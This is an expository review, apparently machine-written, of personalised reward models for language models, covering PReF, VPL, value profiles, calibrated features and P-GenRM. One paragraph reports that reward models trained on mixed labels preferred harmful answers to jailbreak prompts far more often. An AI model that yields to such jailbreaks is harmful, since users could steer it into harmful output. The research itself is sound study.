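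Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why with a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average, because otherwise changing its score would reduce the penalty. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every other response, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

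A model that takes the deadline as an input could recommend the critique when there is a week left and quick fixes on the last day. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 to Nora on average, compared with 3 for always giving quick fixes.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still matches average worth if hidden circumstances shift each response's worth by independent random amounts from the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. Passing moods might behave like that. Hidden circumstances cause trouble when they interact with the response, as Nora's deadline does by changing the worth of the critique by 10 points but not that of the other two responses.

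Even a better algorithm cannot always recover the average from Nora's votes. If gentle comments are worth 3 points more than blunt ones on half of her days and 1 point less on the rest, they are better on average. If they are worth 1 point more on half of her days and 3 points less on the rest, blunt comments are better. Her votes split evenly in both cases, because a vote records which response she preferred but not by how much.

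The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and must generalise to new prompts, so Halpern and colleagues describe them as only approximating the Borda rule. Many developers also reduce repeated votes on a pair of responses to the majority's choice before training. This produces a different rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win and would put Nora's full critique first. Neither rule would give her quick fixes on deadline days and a full critique on other days.

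Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on real preference data in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on both kinds of label, without marking which was which, preferred it for 25.1%.

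They also trained models that output a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the text could explain a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the mixture. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning that a circumstance is missing, but could not tell from it which one.

Votes alone cannot even show that a circumstance is missing for a given pair of responses. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that an even split in votes fits three different populations: one where half the people firmly prefer each response, one where everyone wavers, and one where nobody has a preference but the software forces a choice. Asking the same people again identifies the firm split, because people with firm preferences repeat their answers. Allowing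 "no preference" as an answer identifies the population that has none. For the repeat test to work on Nora, she would need to have the same amount of time left when asked again.

### Values tied to surface features

If the votes fit both a value and a surface feature, a model's prediction depends on which of the two it relies on. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures this by first presenting choices in which the value and the surface feature occur together, then choices in which they are separated. In its motivating example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or family doctors.

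The test works as follows:

1. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices. In each, the user picks an option that combines one value with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language, over an option that combines justice with informal language.
2. The model then predicts a new choice in which the features have changed places. One option avoids harm in informal language, and the other serves justice in formal language.
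3. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

The values came from Ross's duties and Schwartz's list. The surface features were those that raters judged shallow and widely applicable, with neither option clearly better. Across nine models, 30% of predictions followed the value and the rest followed the surface feature. Every model followed the value less than half the time, and larger models generally did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

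The examples support both explanations equally, so a low score here is not exactly an error. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. It is also unsurprising that 40 examples helped no more than 5, since the same two features are tied together in all of them. A single choice that separated the value from the feature would have been more informative than any number of these. The benchmark does establish that these models have a strong tendency to settle the ambiguity in favour of style, which matters because real votes are ambiguous in the same way, though less completely.

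To check whether the values were noticeable in the text, Ashkinaze and colleagues told people which value a user preferred and asked which option that user would pick. In 91% of 200 trials, they picked the option that expressed the value. This figure is not comparable to the models' 30%, because the participants did not have to infer the value from choices. Language models also did well when told the values, so their weak point seems to be inferring values from choices. The benchmark has no result for how well people would do that.

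### How much a few choices can settle

Even without this ambiguity, there might be too few votes to learn from. Suppose ten yes/no circumstances could affect how blunt Nora wants her comments, such as whether the application is due today, whether the draft is finished and whether her manager will read the comments. For bluntness alone, there are then 10 single effects to learn, 45 pairs of circumstances that might interact, and 1,024 combinations in all, each of which could in principle call for its own preference.

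Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that N choices between two options give N bits of information about a user, enough to tell apart at most 2ᴺ reward functions. If each of the ten circumstances can only push Nora towards bluntness, push her away from it or do nothing, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible patterns, and telling them apart takes about 16 bits. Allowing the same three possibilities for each of the 45 pairs adds another 71 bits. Even the median PRISM user in PersonalRewardBench supplies only 22 choices, or at most 22 bits.

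Inconsistent choices provide even less information. If Nora follows her real preference 88% of the time, as in her table, each choice provides at most 0.47 bits. Her 22 choices then provide at most about 10 bits, which is not enough to determine even the ten single effects.

A model may not need to consider every pattern. Perhaps only a few interactions matter, as the success of weighted sums in other tasks suggests. If exactly one of the 45 pairs interacts, in one of two directions, there are 90 possibilities and the model has 6.5 bits to learn. If everything else about Nora is known, about 14 well-chosen comparisons could in principle identify the right one. Choosing those comparisons is a separate problem, and votes on whatever questions she happens to bring would be much less efficient.

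People also resemble one another. Suppose every user belonged to one of eight types, each with its own table of 1,024 preferences. A model could learn the eight tables from everyone's votes, and would then need only three bits of information to identify a new user's type, however complicated the tables were. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that learning many users' preferences jointly substantially reduces the number of choices needed from each, assuming a few underlying features describe all the items. Yao and colleagues also found that people's reported priorities were most alike when the people shared a culture and the priorities concerned the same topic.

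Singh and colleagues build on this by training a language model on over a million artificial preferences from invented users, so that it learns to adapt to a new user from a few choices. In a small test with real people, its answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 70% of the time. This is encouraging, but the model could have won by matching each person's general taste, so the result does not show that it learned how anyone's preferences change with circumstances.

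Preference patterns learned across many users are less helpful for predicting the choices of people who do not share them. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes one user who wants concise answers for some tasks and detailed ones for others, and a second user who wants the reverse. One user's votes may not help a model learn the other's preferences. A model can learn the two patterns as separate types if both are common, but if the second is rare, it will probably group that user with the majority, and a handful of votes may not correct this.

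### Preferences that form when someone asks

This counting assumes that Nora has a fixed pattern of preferences for her votes to reveal. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic collect decades of research that casts doubt on this assumption. They argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever cues are available.

The main evidence is the *preference reversal*. In the classic version, people choose between a bet likely to pay a little and a bet with a small chance of paying a lot. Many choose the first but ask a higher price to sell the second. The choice and the price should both show which bet the person values more, but they indicate different bets. Slovic, in an article also called *The construction of preference*, says that such results raise difficult questions about the nature of human values.

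No single score for each bet can fit both answers. The same may be true of scores for chatbot responses. If Nora rates encouragement above criticism on a slider but picks criticism when she sees the two side by side, there is no neutral way for a model to determine which answer reflects her real preference.

On a strong reading of the objection, a person's answers reflect no underlying value, and a model said to recover one has only captured an artefact of the question. The reversals do not require this conclusion. They are systematic, so the method of asking acts like another circumstance that interacts with the options, and a model could learn its effect. On a weaker reading, a person may construct each preference from fairly stable considerations, as Nora might if she weighed candour and encouragement afresh every time. A reward model can then still predict what she will choose in a chat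 window, but its developers have less justification for presenting the result as what she values regardless of how she is asked.

### Reward models built from conversation

If people work out what they want while answering, a system might do better to help them do this than to collect quick votes. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built such a system on GPT-3.5. It shows the participant a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour and asks for comments. The language model then suggests which features the participant seems to be using, along with others they might consider, and the participant explains why these do or do not matter. Next, the participant comments on the example the model is least sure about. The *verbal reward model* is a language model that reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour.

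An explanation can carry far more information than the single bit in a binary vote. A participant can say "Blunt is fine unless it's due today" in one sentence, but it would take many votes to establish the same preference. The participant also says which feature mattered, so it doesn't have to be inferred.

Blair and colleagues tested the system in two studies. In one, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples in a small grid world behaved respectfully towards other agents. In the other, nine people decided dilemmas from the Moral Machine. The researchers compared the system with a version that had examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on up to 30 of a participant's own labels.

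| | Respectful behaviour | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue (4 or 6 examples) | 68% | 65% |
| Without it (same number of examples) | 59% | 53% |
| Best network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Best network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The figures for respectful behaviour give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing gets 50%.)

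The dialogue did best where people disagreed most and labels were few. Participants had quite different ideas of respect, and a network trained on their pooled labels did no better than guessing. They agreed more about the Moral Machine, where networks with enough labels outperformed the dialogue. The advantage of reflection in that study is also uncertain, since it had nine participants and the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 percentage points.

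The conversations also contain some evidence about interactions. People used between one and seven features to judge respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Most combined their features through conditional and hierarchical rules. As with the kidney decisions, a hierarchy of yes-or-no features can be represented without interactions, but a conditional rule may need them.

Reflection also changed some participants' views. In the study of respect, seven of the 21 revised their view enough to repeat the first stage, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to consider new features. Participants labelled the test scenarios only after the conversation. If they had adopted a feature the system suggested, the system had helped to shape the labels, which gave its reward model an advantage in predicting them. The version without dialogue lacked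 this advantage, so part of the 9-point gain may come from influence rather than better understanding. Collecting labels before the conversation as well, and again some weeks later, would show how much participants had changed their minds and whether the change lasted.

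## Reward models that give each user a fixed set of weights

A user can say "Blunt is fine unless it's due today" in a conversation, but most personalised reward models cannot store that condition. They keep a fixed set of numbers for each user, and context affects the score mainly through parts of the model that all users share. Fixed numbers can still produce preferences that change with the situation. For example, a constant weight on the feature "suits the time left" favours blunt comments on some days and gentle ones on others. The model's design determines which of these changes it can produce.

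| Design | Formula | Particular to the user | How context enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorisation | r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y) | The weights λ | The shared functions φ read the prompt |
| Variational preference learning | r(x, y, z) | A vector z, computed from past choices | A shared network reads z together with the prompt |
| Relevance-weighted value profile | s_v = u_v · r_v | The importance u_v of each value | A shared program rates each value's relevance r_v |
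| Calibrated features | R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + … + θ_M φ′_M(s) | The weights θ, and φ′ if each user teaches it | φ′ reshapes each feature to fit the situation |

### Reward factorisation

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, split each user's reward into J *base functions*, which everyone shares, and J weights, which belong to the user. A neural network reads the prompt and the response together and outputs the J base scores. The user's reward is their weighted sum. The method, PReF, has four steps:

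1. Collect choices from many users on the same pairs of responses, and arrange them in a grid with a row for each user and a column for each pair.
2. Approximate the grid as the product of two smaller ones, one holding user weights and the other holding scores for the pairs. The standard technique for this is singular value decomposition, and its output serves as a starting point.
3. Adjust the weights and the network together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, with a penalty on large weights.
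4. For a new user, keep the base functions as they are and fit only the J weights. The next question is always the pair whose predicted outcome is most uncertain, given the answers so far.

Step 3 includes a penalty because doubling every base function and halving every weight would leave the predictions unchanged. Many other combinations of functions and weights fit the same choices equally well, so a single weight has no fixed meaning, and a developer can't take a weight of 0.8 as a measure of how much a user cares about candour.

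Because the base functions read the prompt, context can enter through them. Let d_j be the score that base function j gives to blunt comments minus the score it gives to gentle ones. A user's preference for bluntness in a situation is then λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + …, where the λs stay fixed and the ds depend on the situation. Suppose training has produced two base functions:

| | Finished, a week left | Finished, due today | Unfinished, a week left | Unfinished, due today |
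|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ (bluntness) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d₂ (bluntness that suits the stage) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

With weights of 0 and 2, the model reproduces Nora's table of 2, −2, −2 and 2. With weights of −2 and 0, it reproduces Tom's wish for gentle comments everywhere. Two fixed weights per person are therefore enough to represent a person-context interaction, and even Nora's interaction between the deadline and the draft. The model represents that second interaction in d₂, which it learned from all users.

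Another colleague, Lena, wants blunt comments with a week left and gentle ones on the last day, whatever the state of the draft. Her table is 2, −2, 2 and −2, which no pair of weights can produce. If the four situations are equally common, the best fit sets both weights to zero and predicts a 50% chance of each choice in every situation. A third base function would solve the problem, but training will produce one only if enough other people choose as Lena does.

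Each extra base function also adds a weight to learn from each user. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six functions. Four of the six could in principle cover every pattern of bluntness across Lena's four situations, which would leave two for length, humour and everything else. With ten yes/no circumstances instead of two, six functions can cover only a small family of patterns.

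### How well PReF adapts to new users

With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF beat a shared reward model by 10–15% on a standard measure of how well scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones. Asking 15 selected questions worked as well as asking more than 40 random ones.

Language models supplied the preferences in these tests, because step 1 needs many people to judge the same pairs and PRISM's participants did not do this. In one dataset, each of 84 simulated users had two traits, such as preferring concise answers. These users kept the same traits for every prompt, so the dataset cannot test whether the weights can capture preferences that change with context.

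Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices from which PReF learned their weights, then 15 more between a default GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it. The volunteers picked the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Shenfeld and colleagues did not test answers personalised for somebody else, so the result could partly reflect changes that most of the volunteers would have liked.

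### Weights that allow for uncertainty

A weight fitted to three choices is less reliable than one fitted to thirty, but PReF uses both as if they were exact. Variational reward factorisation (VRF), a 2026 method by Lee and colleagues, represents each user as a bell-shaped distribution in a shared space. The model forms this distribution by combining one from each past pair, with more precise ones counting for more. Each base function also has a distribution in this space, and the function gets a larger weight the closer its distribution is to the user's.

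VRF then makes its predictions more cautious when the base functions disagree. If μ is the weighted average of their score differences and v is the weighted variance, the predicted probability is

σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)).

Suppose Nora's weight is split evenly between two functions, one that scores blunt comments 3 points higher than gentle ones and another that scores them 1 point lower. The mean difference μ is then 1 and the variance v is 4, and the model predicts that she will pick the blunt comments 65% of the time. If both functions scored blunt comments 1 point higher, μ would still be 1 but v would be 0, and the prediction would be 73%.

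Lee and colleagues treat a user whose choices spread over several styles as more uncertain than one who keeps to a single style. This is sensible when the user's tastes are unclear, but dependence on context can be mistaken for uncertainty. Someone who reliably wants one style at work and another at home would look uncertain, unless a base function already captured the difference. Lee and colleagues leave adapting the user's weights to each query for future work.

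VRF's weights are also never negative and always add up to 1, so if every base function favours blunt comments in a particular situation, the model must predict that every user prefers them in that situation.

On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a shared model. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. The gain in accuracy may come more from cautious predictions than from knowledge of the user, because without the variance adjustment VRF scored only 58.2%, worse than the shared model.

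Fitting weights to a new person can be worse than not personalising at all. In one of the same comparisons, on a dataset of artificial users with very diverse tastes, PReF scored 81.1% for new users, while the shared model scored 90.5%. PReF scored 94.4% for users it had trained on.

### Whether the weights matter on real data

A personalised model can outperform an ordinary one just because it has had extra training on relevant data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of this training from that of personalisation by writing each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

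The experiment used Community Alignment, a multi-country collection of preferences, with 200 people and a median of 225 pairs per person. The full model correctly predicted about 67% of choices, three percentage points more than the reward model it started from. Removing the personal deviations changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The deviations brought no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For new Community Alignment users, weights fitted to five pairs were about 1.2 points less accurate than the shared weights.

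The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. When Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The real data therefore probably contain no personal differences this large and simple, but they could contain weaker ones, or ones that depend on context in a way the model's features do not capture.

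*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports similar evidence from a comparison of systems that pick one of 64 candidate texts for a user. Giving each user somebody else's fitted parameters or past choices changed ROUGE-L scores by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including PReF and variational preference learning. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1.

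A formatting mistake inflated some earlier results. The code released with LoRe, another factorised model from 2025, stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

On some datasets, personalisation can improve predictions only slightly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. Predicting the majority's choice would match each of the five most active annotators 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues suspect that people are at most about 90% consistent with themselves. If so, personalisation could raise accuracy by only three to nine percentage points. They also report that personalising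 a reward model can lower its performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

### Variational preference learning

Reward factorisation multiplies a user's weights by shared scores. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which uses two networks instead. The first, the encoder, computes a vector z from a user's past pairs. The second computes a score from z, the prompt and a response. A new user answers a few survey questions (two to eight in the original experiments), and the encoder computes their vector without further training.

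Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average of ln P(the user's choices, given z) − β · KL.

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the user's distribution of z for differing from a standard bell curve. For one component of z with mean μ and variance s², the penalty is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It is zero when μ is 0 and s² is 1, in which case the component has the same distribution for everyone. A mean of 2 with a variance of 1 gives a penalty of 2. The number β sets how much the penalty matters.

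In principle, the second network can store a different table of preferences for every region of z. It could use Nora's table when z is near 1, Lena's when z is near 0 and Tom's when z is near −1. A single number per user would then be enough to capture any dependence on context, because it only has to identify which table applies. A large enough network can represent any reversal, provided that the prompt mentions the circumstances.

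The vector may also lack the information needed to distinguish two users. Nora and Lena make the same choices on finished drafts. If their survey answers all concern finished drafts, the encoder can't tell them apart, and the model will make the same predictions for both on unfinished drafts. A more flexible network can't fix this, but asking them a single question about an unfinished draft could.

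The original tests of VPL used artificial users whose preferences never changed. In one test, half the users always preferred the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and the test included only pairs of responses on which the two groups would disagree. VPL predicted 75% of the choices correctly, while a single model shared by all users did no better than guessing. With four types of user, VPL predicted 61% correctly and the shared model 53%.

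Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the vector can end up empty. They reversed every choice in a user's history, to imitate someone with the opposite tastes. In failed runs, the encoder gave both users practically the same vector, and the second network had learned to predict without it. Statisticians call this *posterior collapse*. Kim and Kim also counted the active components of z, meaning those that vary noticeably from one user's data to another's:

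| | Two types: accuracy | Two types: active | Four types: accuracy | Four types: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 62.3% | – | 57.1% | – |
| VPL | 62.4% | 88% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Kim and Kim's method | 63.3% | 93% | 61.6% | 82% |

With four types, VPL collapsed into a shared model. With two, the vector was active, but VPL was still no more accurate than the shared model. An active vector varies with its input data, but that variation may have little to do with what the user prefers.

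A weaker penalty on z does not prevent the collapse. VPL collapsed on the four-type data at all three values of β that Kim and Kim tried, and on the two-type data it collapsed fully at the smallest value. They suggest that this happens because noisy choices make a useful vector hard to learn, and because the prompt and response already contain enough information for the second network to predict fairly well without it.

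Their remedy trains the encoder so that reversing a user's choices also reverses the sign of the vector's mean, which is impossible if the vector is empty. They also change how the model refines the vector and how strongly the vector affects the score. Each of the four simulated types of user has one fixed aim, so the improvement shows that the model is better at telling types of user apart, but not that the vector captures how one person's wishes change.

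VPL scored 59.2% on real choices from PRISM in Lee and colleagues' comparison, slightly below the shared model. It may also make poor use of longer histories. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests with simulated users, its win rate over ordinary responses was 80% after both ten and twenty answers, while PReF's rose from 83% to 85%.

### Value profiles weighted by relevance

Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe each user with named values, unlike the unnamed vectors in VPL. A 57-item questionnaire gives each user a score on 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's list. They subtract the user's average from each score, so a positive score u_v means that value v matters more to this person than their values do on average. A language model then rates each value's relevance to the query, r_v, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest products s_v = u_v · r_v go into the instructions for the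 language model that writes the answer, along with up to two relevant values with negative scores, which are given as lower priorities.

Suppose Nora asks whether to leave a steady job and work for herself, and then asks whether to accept an offer in another city when her father is ill.

| Value | Nora's score | Relevance, then product: working for herself | Relevance, then product: job in another city |
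|---|---|---|---|
| Independent action | 1.2 | 1 → 1.2 | 0.5 → 0.6 |
| Caring | 0.8 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.8 |
| Achievement | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Personal security | −0.6 | 1 → −0.6 | 0 → 0 |

For the first question, the method selects independent action and achievement, and names security as a lower priority. For the second, it selects caring first and independent action second, although none of Nora's scores changed.

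However, the product can't produce every reversal. When independence and caring are equally relevant, independence always comes first. If Nora's score for independence had been more than twice her score for caring, caring could have come first only if independence were completely irrelevant. These limits matter because, in Yao and colleagues' data, questionnaire scores hardly predicted which of two values a person would put first in a particular case.

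A value also can't change sign from one question to another. Nora's product for security is −0.6, −0.3 or 0, whatever she asks. If she cared about security only when somebody depended on her income, the method could stop playing security down in those cases, but the product could never become positive. Subtracting each person's average makes this restriction common, because anyone whose scores are not all equal ends up with some negative ones, even if they rate every value as important.

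The method can also represent only some differences between people. Higher relevance raises the product for users with a positive score and lowers it for users with a negative one, which is a person-context interaction. But two users with the same profile always get the same ranking, because all users share the same relevance ratings. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same scenario may raise different values for different people, and suggest personalising relevance in future work.

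They tested the method on invented dilemmas, each between two conflicting values, using the profiles of 152 real people. A second language model rated how strongly each answer expressed every value. The main score is the correlation between the relevant values' ranking in the profile and their ranking in the answer, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Another model rated the answer's logic from 1 to 5.

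| What shaped the answer | Match with profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus changes to the model's internal activations | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The selected values, plus extra training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

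Demographics were almost useless, and a few selected values did better than the whole profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the selected values' advantage to choosing them for each query and contrasting them with the user's lower priorities. The contrast may account for most of that advantage. In a smaller test, leaving out the lower priorities reduced the match from 0.363 to 0.295, about what the full profile achieved in the main test.

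The effect was modest when people judged the answers. On a scale from 1 to 6, 51 participants rated the presence of the selected values at 4.62, compared with 4.44 for answers written without any information about the user.

None of these scores measures whether users liked the answers. The method steers what a language model writes, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say predicting users' choices is not their goal. A close match means the answer reflects the questionnaire, so if Nora's priorities in a particular case differ from those in her questionnaire, the method can score well by giving her the wrong advice.

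### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also keep the user's preference fixed, but learn the effect of context from people's answers. Their robots start with named features, such as distance from the stove. For each feature φ, a small network computes a *calibrated feature* φ′ from φ and the full state of the scene. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features.

Suppose the robot can pass close to the stove or far from it. With the stove off, φ′ might be 1 on both routes, so distance makes no difference. With the stove on high, φ′ might be 0.1 on the near route and 0.9 on the far one. Each owner's weight θ for this feature is the same in both cases. When the stove is on high, an owner with a weight of 5 prefers the far route by 5 × 0.8 = 4, and an owner with a weight of 2 prefers it by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

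The robot asks two kinds of question. In a *contextual feature query*, it shows the person two scenes and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as keeping its distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the scenes are equal, which is how the robot learns that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. In a *reward preference query*, it shows two scenes and asks which the person prefers overall. Answers to the feature queries are used to train φ′, and answers to the preference queries are then used to train θ.

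The network for φ′ can let context reverse a feature's effect, although Forsey-Smerek and colleagues describe context as changing only how much a feature matters. For example, the network can give a greater distance a higher value in one scene and a lower value in another. It could represent Nora's preferences in the same way, by making calibrated bluntness rise with actual bluntness when the comments suit the stage of her draft and fall when they don't.

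With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference queries as its competitors to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten preference queries, it was up to 15% more accurate. The saving applies only to these queries, which came after 100 contextual queries when context affected one feature, or 300 when it affected three. The competitors had the same number of training queries, so the comparison is fair, but a person teaching a single task would still answer more than 100 questions. The benefit comes when the robot reuses the calibrated features for other tasks. The simulated users' rewards also had the form that the method assumes, a weighted sum of calibrated features.

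Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove, answering 100 contextual queries for each feature. They inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature: the original, and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated every trained version as closer to their preferences than the original. Ratings improved between the 25-answer and 50-answer versions, then levelled off. Participants judged the features by looking at them, so the study does not measure how well a complete reward would predict their choices.

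Fifty answers per feature is a lot to ask of a chatbot user, given that the median PRISM user in PersonalRewardBench has 22 preference pairs in total. Someone would also have to name the features first, which is harder for the qualities of a paragraph than for distances.

The study also offers some direct evidence that people differ in how context affects what they want. For distance from a person, six of the twelve participants wanted roughly the same adjustment, and the other six described five different ones. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A shared rule for when each feature matters would have suited only about half of them.

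## Reward models that infer a user's criteria for each situation

Models with fixed user weights rely on shared features to capture how context affects preferences. Some newer models instead infer, for each request, what that particular user would look for in a response. Such a model could combine the deadline in Nora's request with her choices on earlier deadline days and score gentle comments higher. It could also become better at predicting what most people want on a deadline day, and accuracy scores rarely distinguish this from learning Nora's own criteria.

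### Context first, then preference

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits preference modelling into two steps. The model first selects a context, then evaluates the responses given that context. If someone asks why the sky is blue, the better answer depends on whether they want a scientific account or one for a five-year-old.

The error splits the same way. Let Δ_c be the true difference between two responses' scores in context c, let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate for that context, and let ĉ be the context the model infers. Then

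|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the correct context. The second is the error from inferring the wrong context. Suppose Nora has a finished draft due today, so her preference for blunt comments is −2. Given the deadline, the model estimates −1.5, but if it wrongly infers that she has a week left, it estimates 1.8. The total error is then 3.8, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging her preference and 3.3 from mistaking the context. Mistaking the context adds no error if the model would make the same estimate either way.

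A more detailed context makes the responses easier to judge but is harder to infer. For example, if the context is "the user prefers response A", judging the responses is trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as the original problem.

To test the second step alone, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples in which the preferred response reverses with the context, so a model that isn't given the context can do no better than chance. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response that covers nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, and the one that covers economics is better for a business competition. The dataset states each context either as a one-sentence criterion or as a scenario that implies it.

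| Correct choices, given the context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| A smaller reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same reward model, trained on this kind of data | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The scenarios are harder because the model has to work out what they imply. Training also raised the smaller model's accuracy on another team's data from 67.9% to 78.7%, so it had learned more than the style of one dataset.

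Inferring the context of real votes is much harder. On 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the trained model's accuracy was 77.2% without added context. It rose only to 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, and to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw the vote. The 90.9% figure is inflated, because a context written after seeing the vote can reveal which response won.

These reversals are an effect of context shared by all users, the term b(c), since anyone entering the business competition should prefer the economics essay. Pitis and colleagues also created five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would. The trained model predicted 52.8% of these choices with no profile, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. But each profile was the same for every prompt, so this experiment measures how well the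 model infers general tastes.

### Criteria written for each request

Researchers at Alibaba combine the two steps with information about the user in *P-GenRM*, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Its input is the current request, the candidate responses and three of the user's past choices, plus any preferences the user has stated. It then works in three steps:

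1. It writes a persona for the current scenario, describing what this user probably wants here.
2. It turns the persona into a list of criteria with weights.
3. It marks each response against the criteria and gives it an overall score.

The researchers show the model's analysis of one user for two requests, and say they did not cherry-pick this user. One request is for music recommendations, and the other is a question about whether people are really responsible for their immoral actions.

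| Criterion (names shortened) | Weight for music | Weight for moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 25 |
| Fluency | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity | 10 | – |
| Range of ideas | 10 | – |
| Philosophical engagement | – | 15 |
| Values and tone | 10 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |

The criteria change with the request, but in ways that would suit most people. Almost anyone would want variety in a list of songs and several viewpoints on a question of philosophy. The reasoning also does not always match the weights. For the second request, this user cares more about values when the topic is ethical, according to the analysis, yet the weight on values is half what it was for music.

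Training has three stages. In the first, another language model, OpenAI's o3, writes example analyses using both the user's past choices and their stated preferences, and P-GenRM learns to imitate the ones that pass a filter. In the second, P-GenRM sees only a few past choices and has to infer the preferences itself. It earns a reward for ranking the chosen response first, and a smaller one if a language model judges that its analysis covers what the user had said they wanted. The third stage gradually adds harder cases and rewards only the correct ranking. For the version built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the two halves of PersonalRewardBench rose at every stage:

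| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| After imitation | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| After learning from rewards | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| After the harder cases | 72.7% | 65.3% |

P-GenRM's reported average improvement of 2.31% is a gain of 2.31 percentage points over a reward model that uses SynthesizeMe's fixed persona, averaged over both datasets and two model sizes. At the smaller size, a fine-tuned reward model with no information about the user scored 67.2% and 63.3% on the two datasets, so most of P-GenRM's accuracy does not depend on personalisation.

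P-GenRM can also use extra computation to analyse the same request several times and average the scores, and to add scores based on similar users. To find these users, the researchers turn the written preference analyses into vectors and group them around 50 prototypes. They then adjust each prototype to help predict the choices of the users near it. For a new user, P-GenRM finds the nearest prototype, picks the most similar users in that group, and scores the responses as if for each of them.

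| Scores averaged | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
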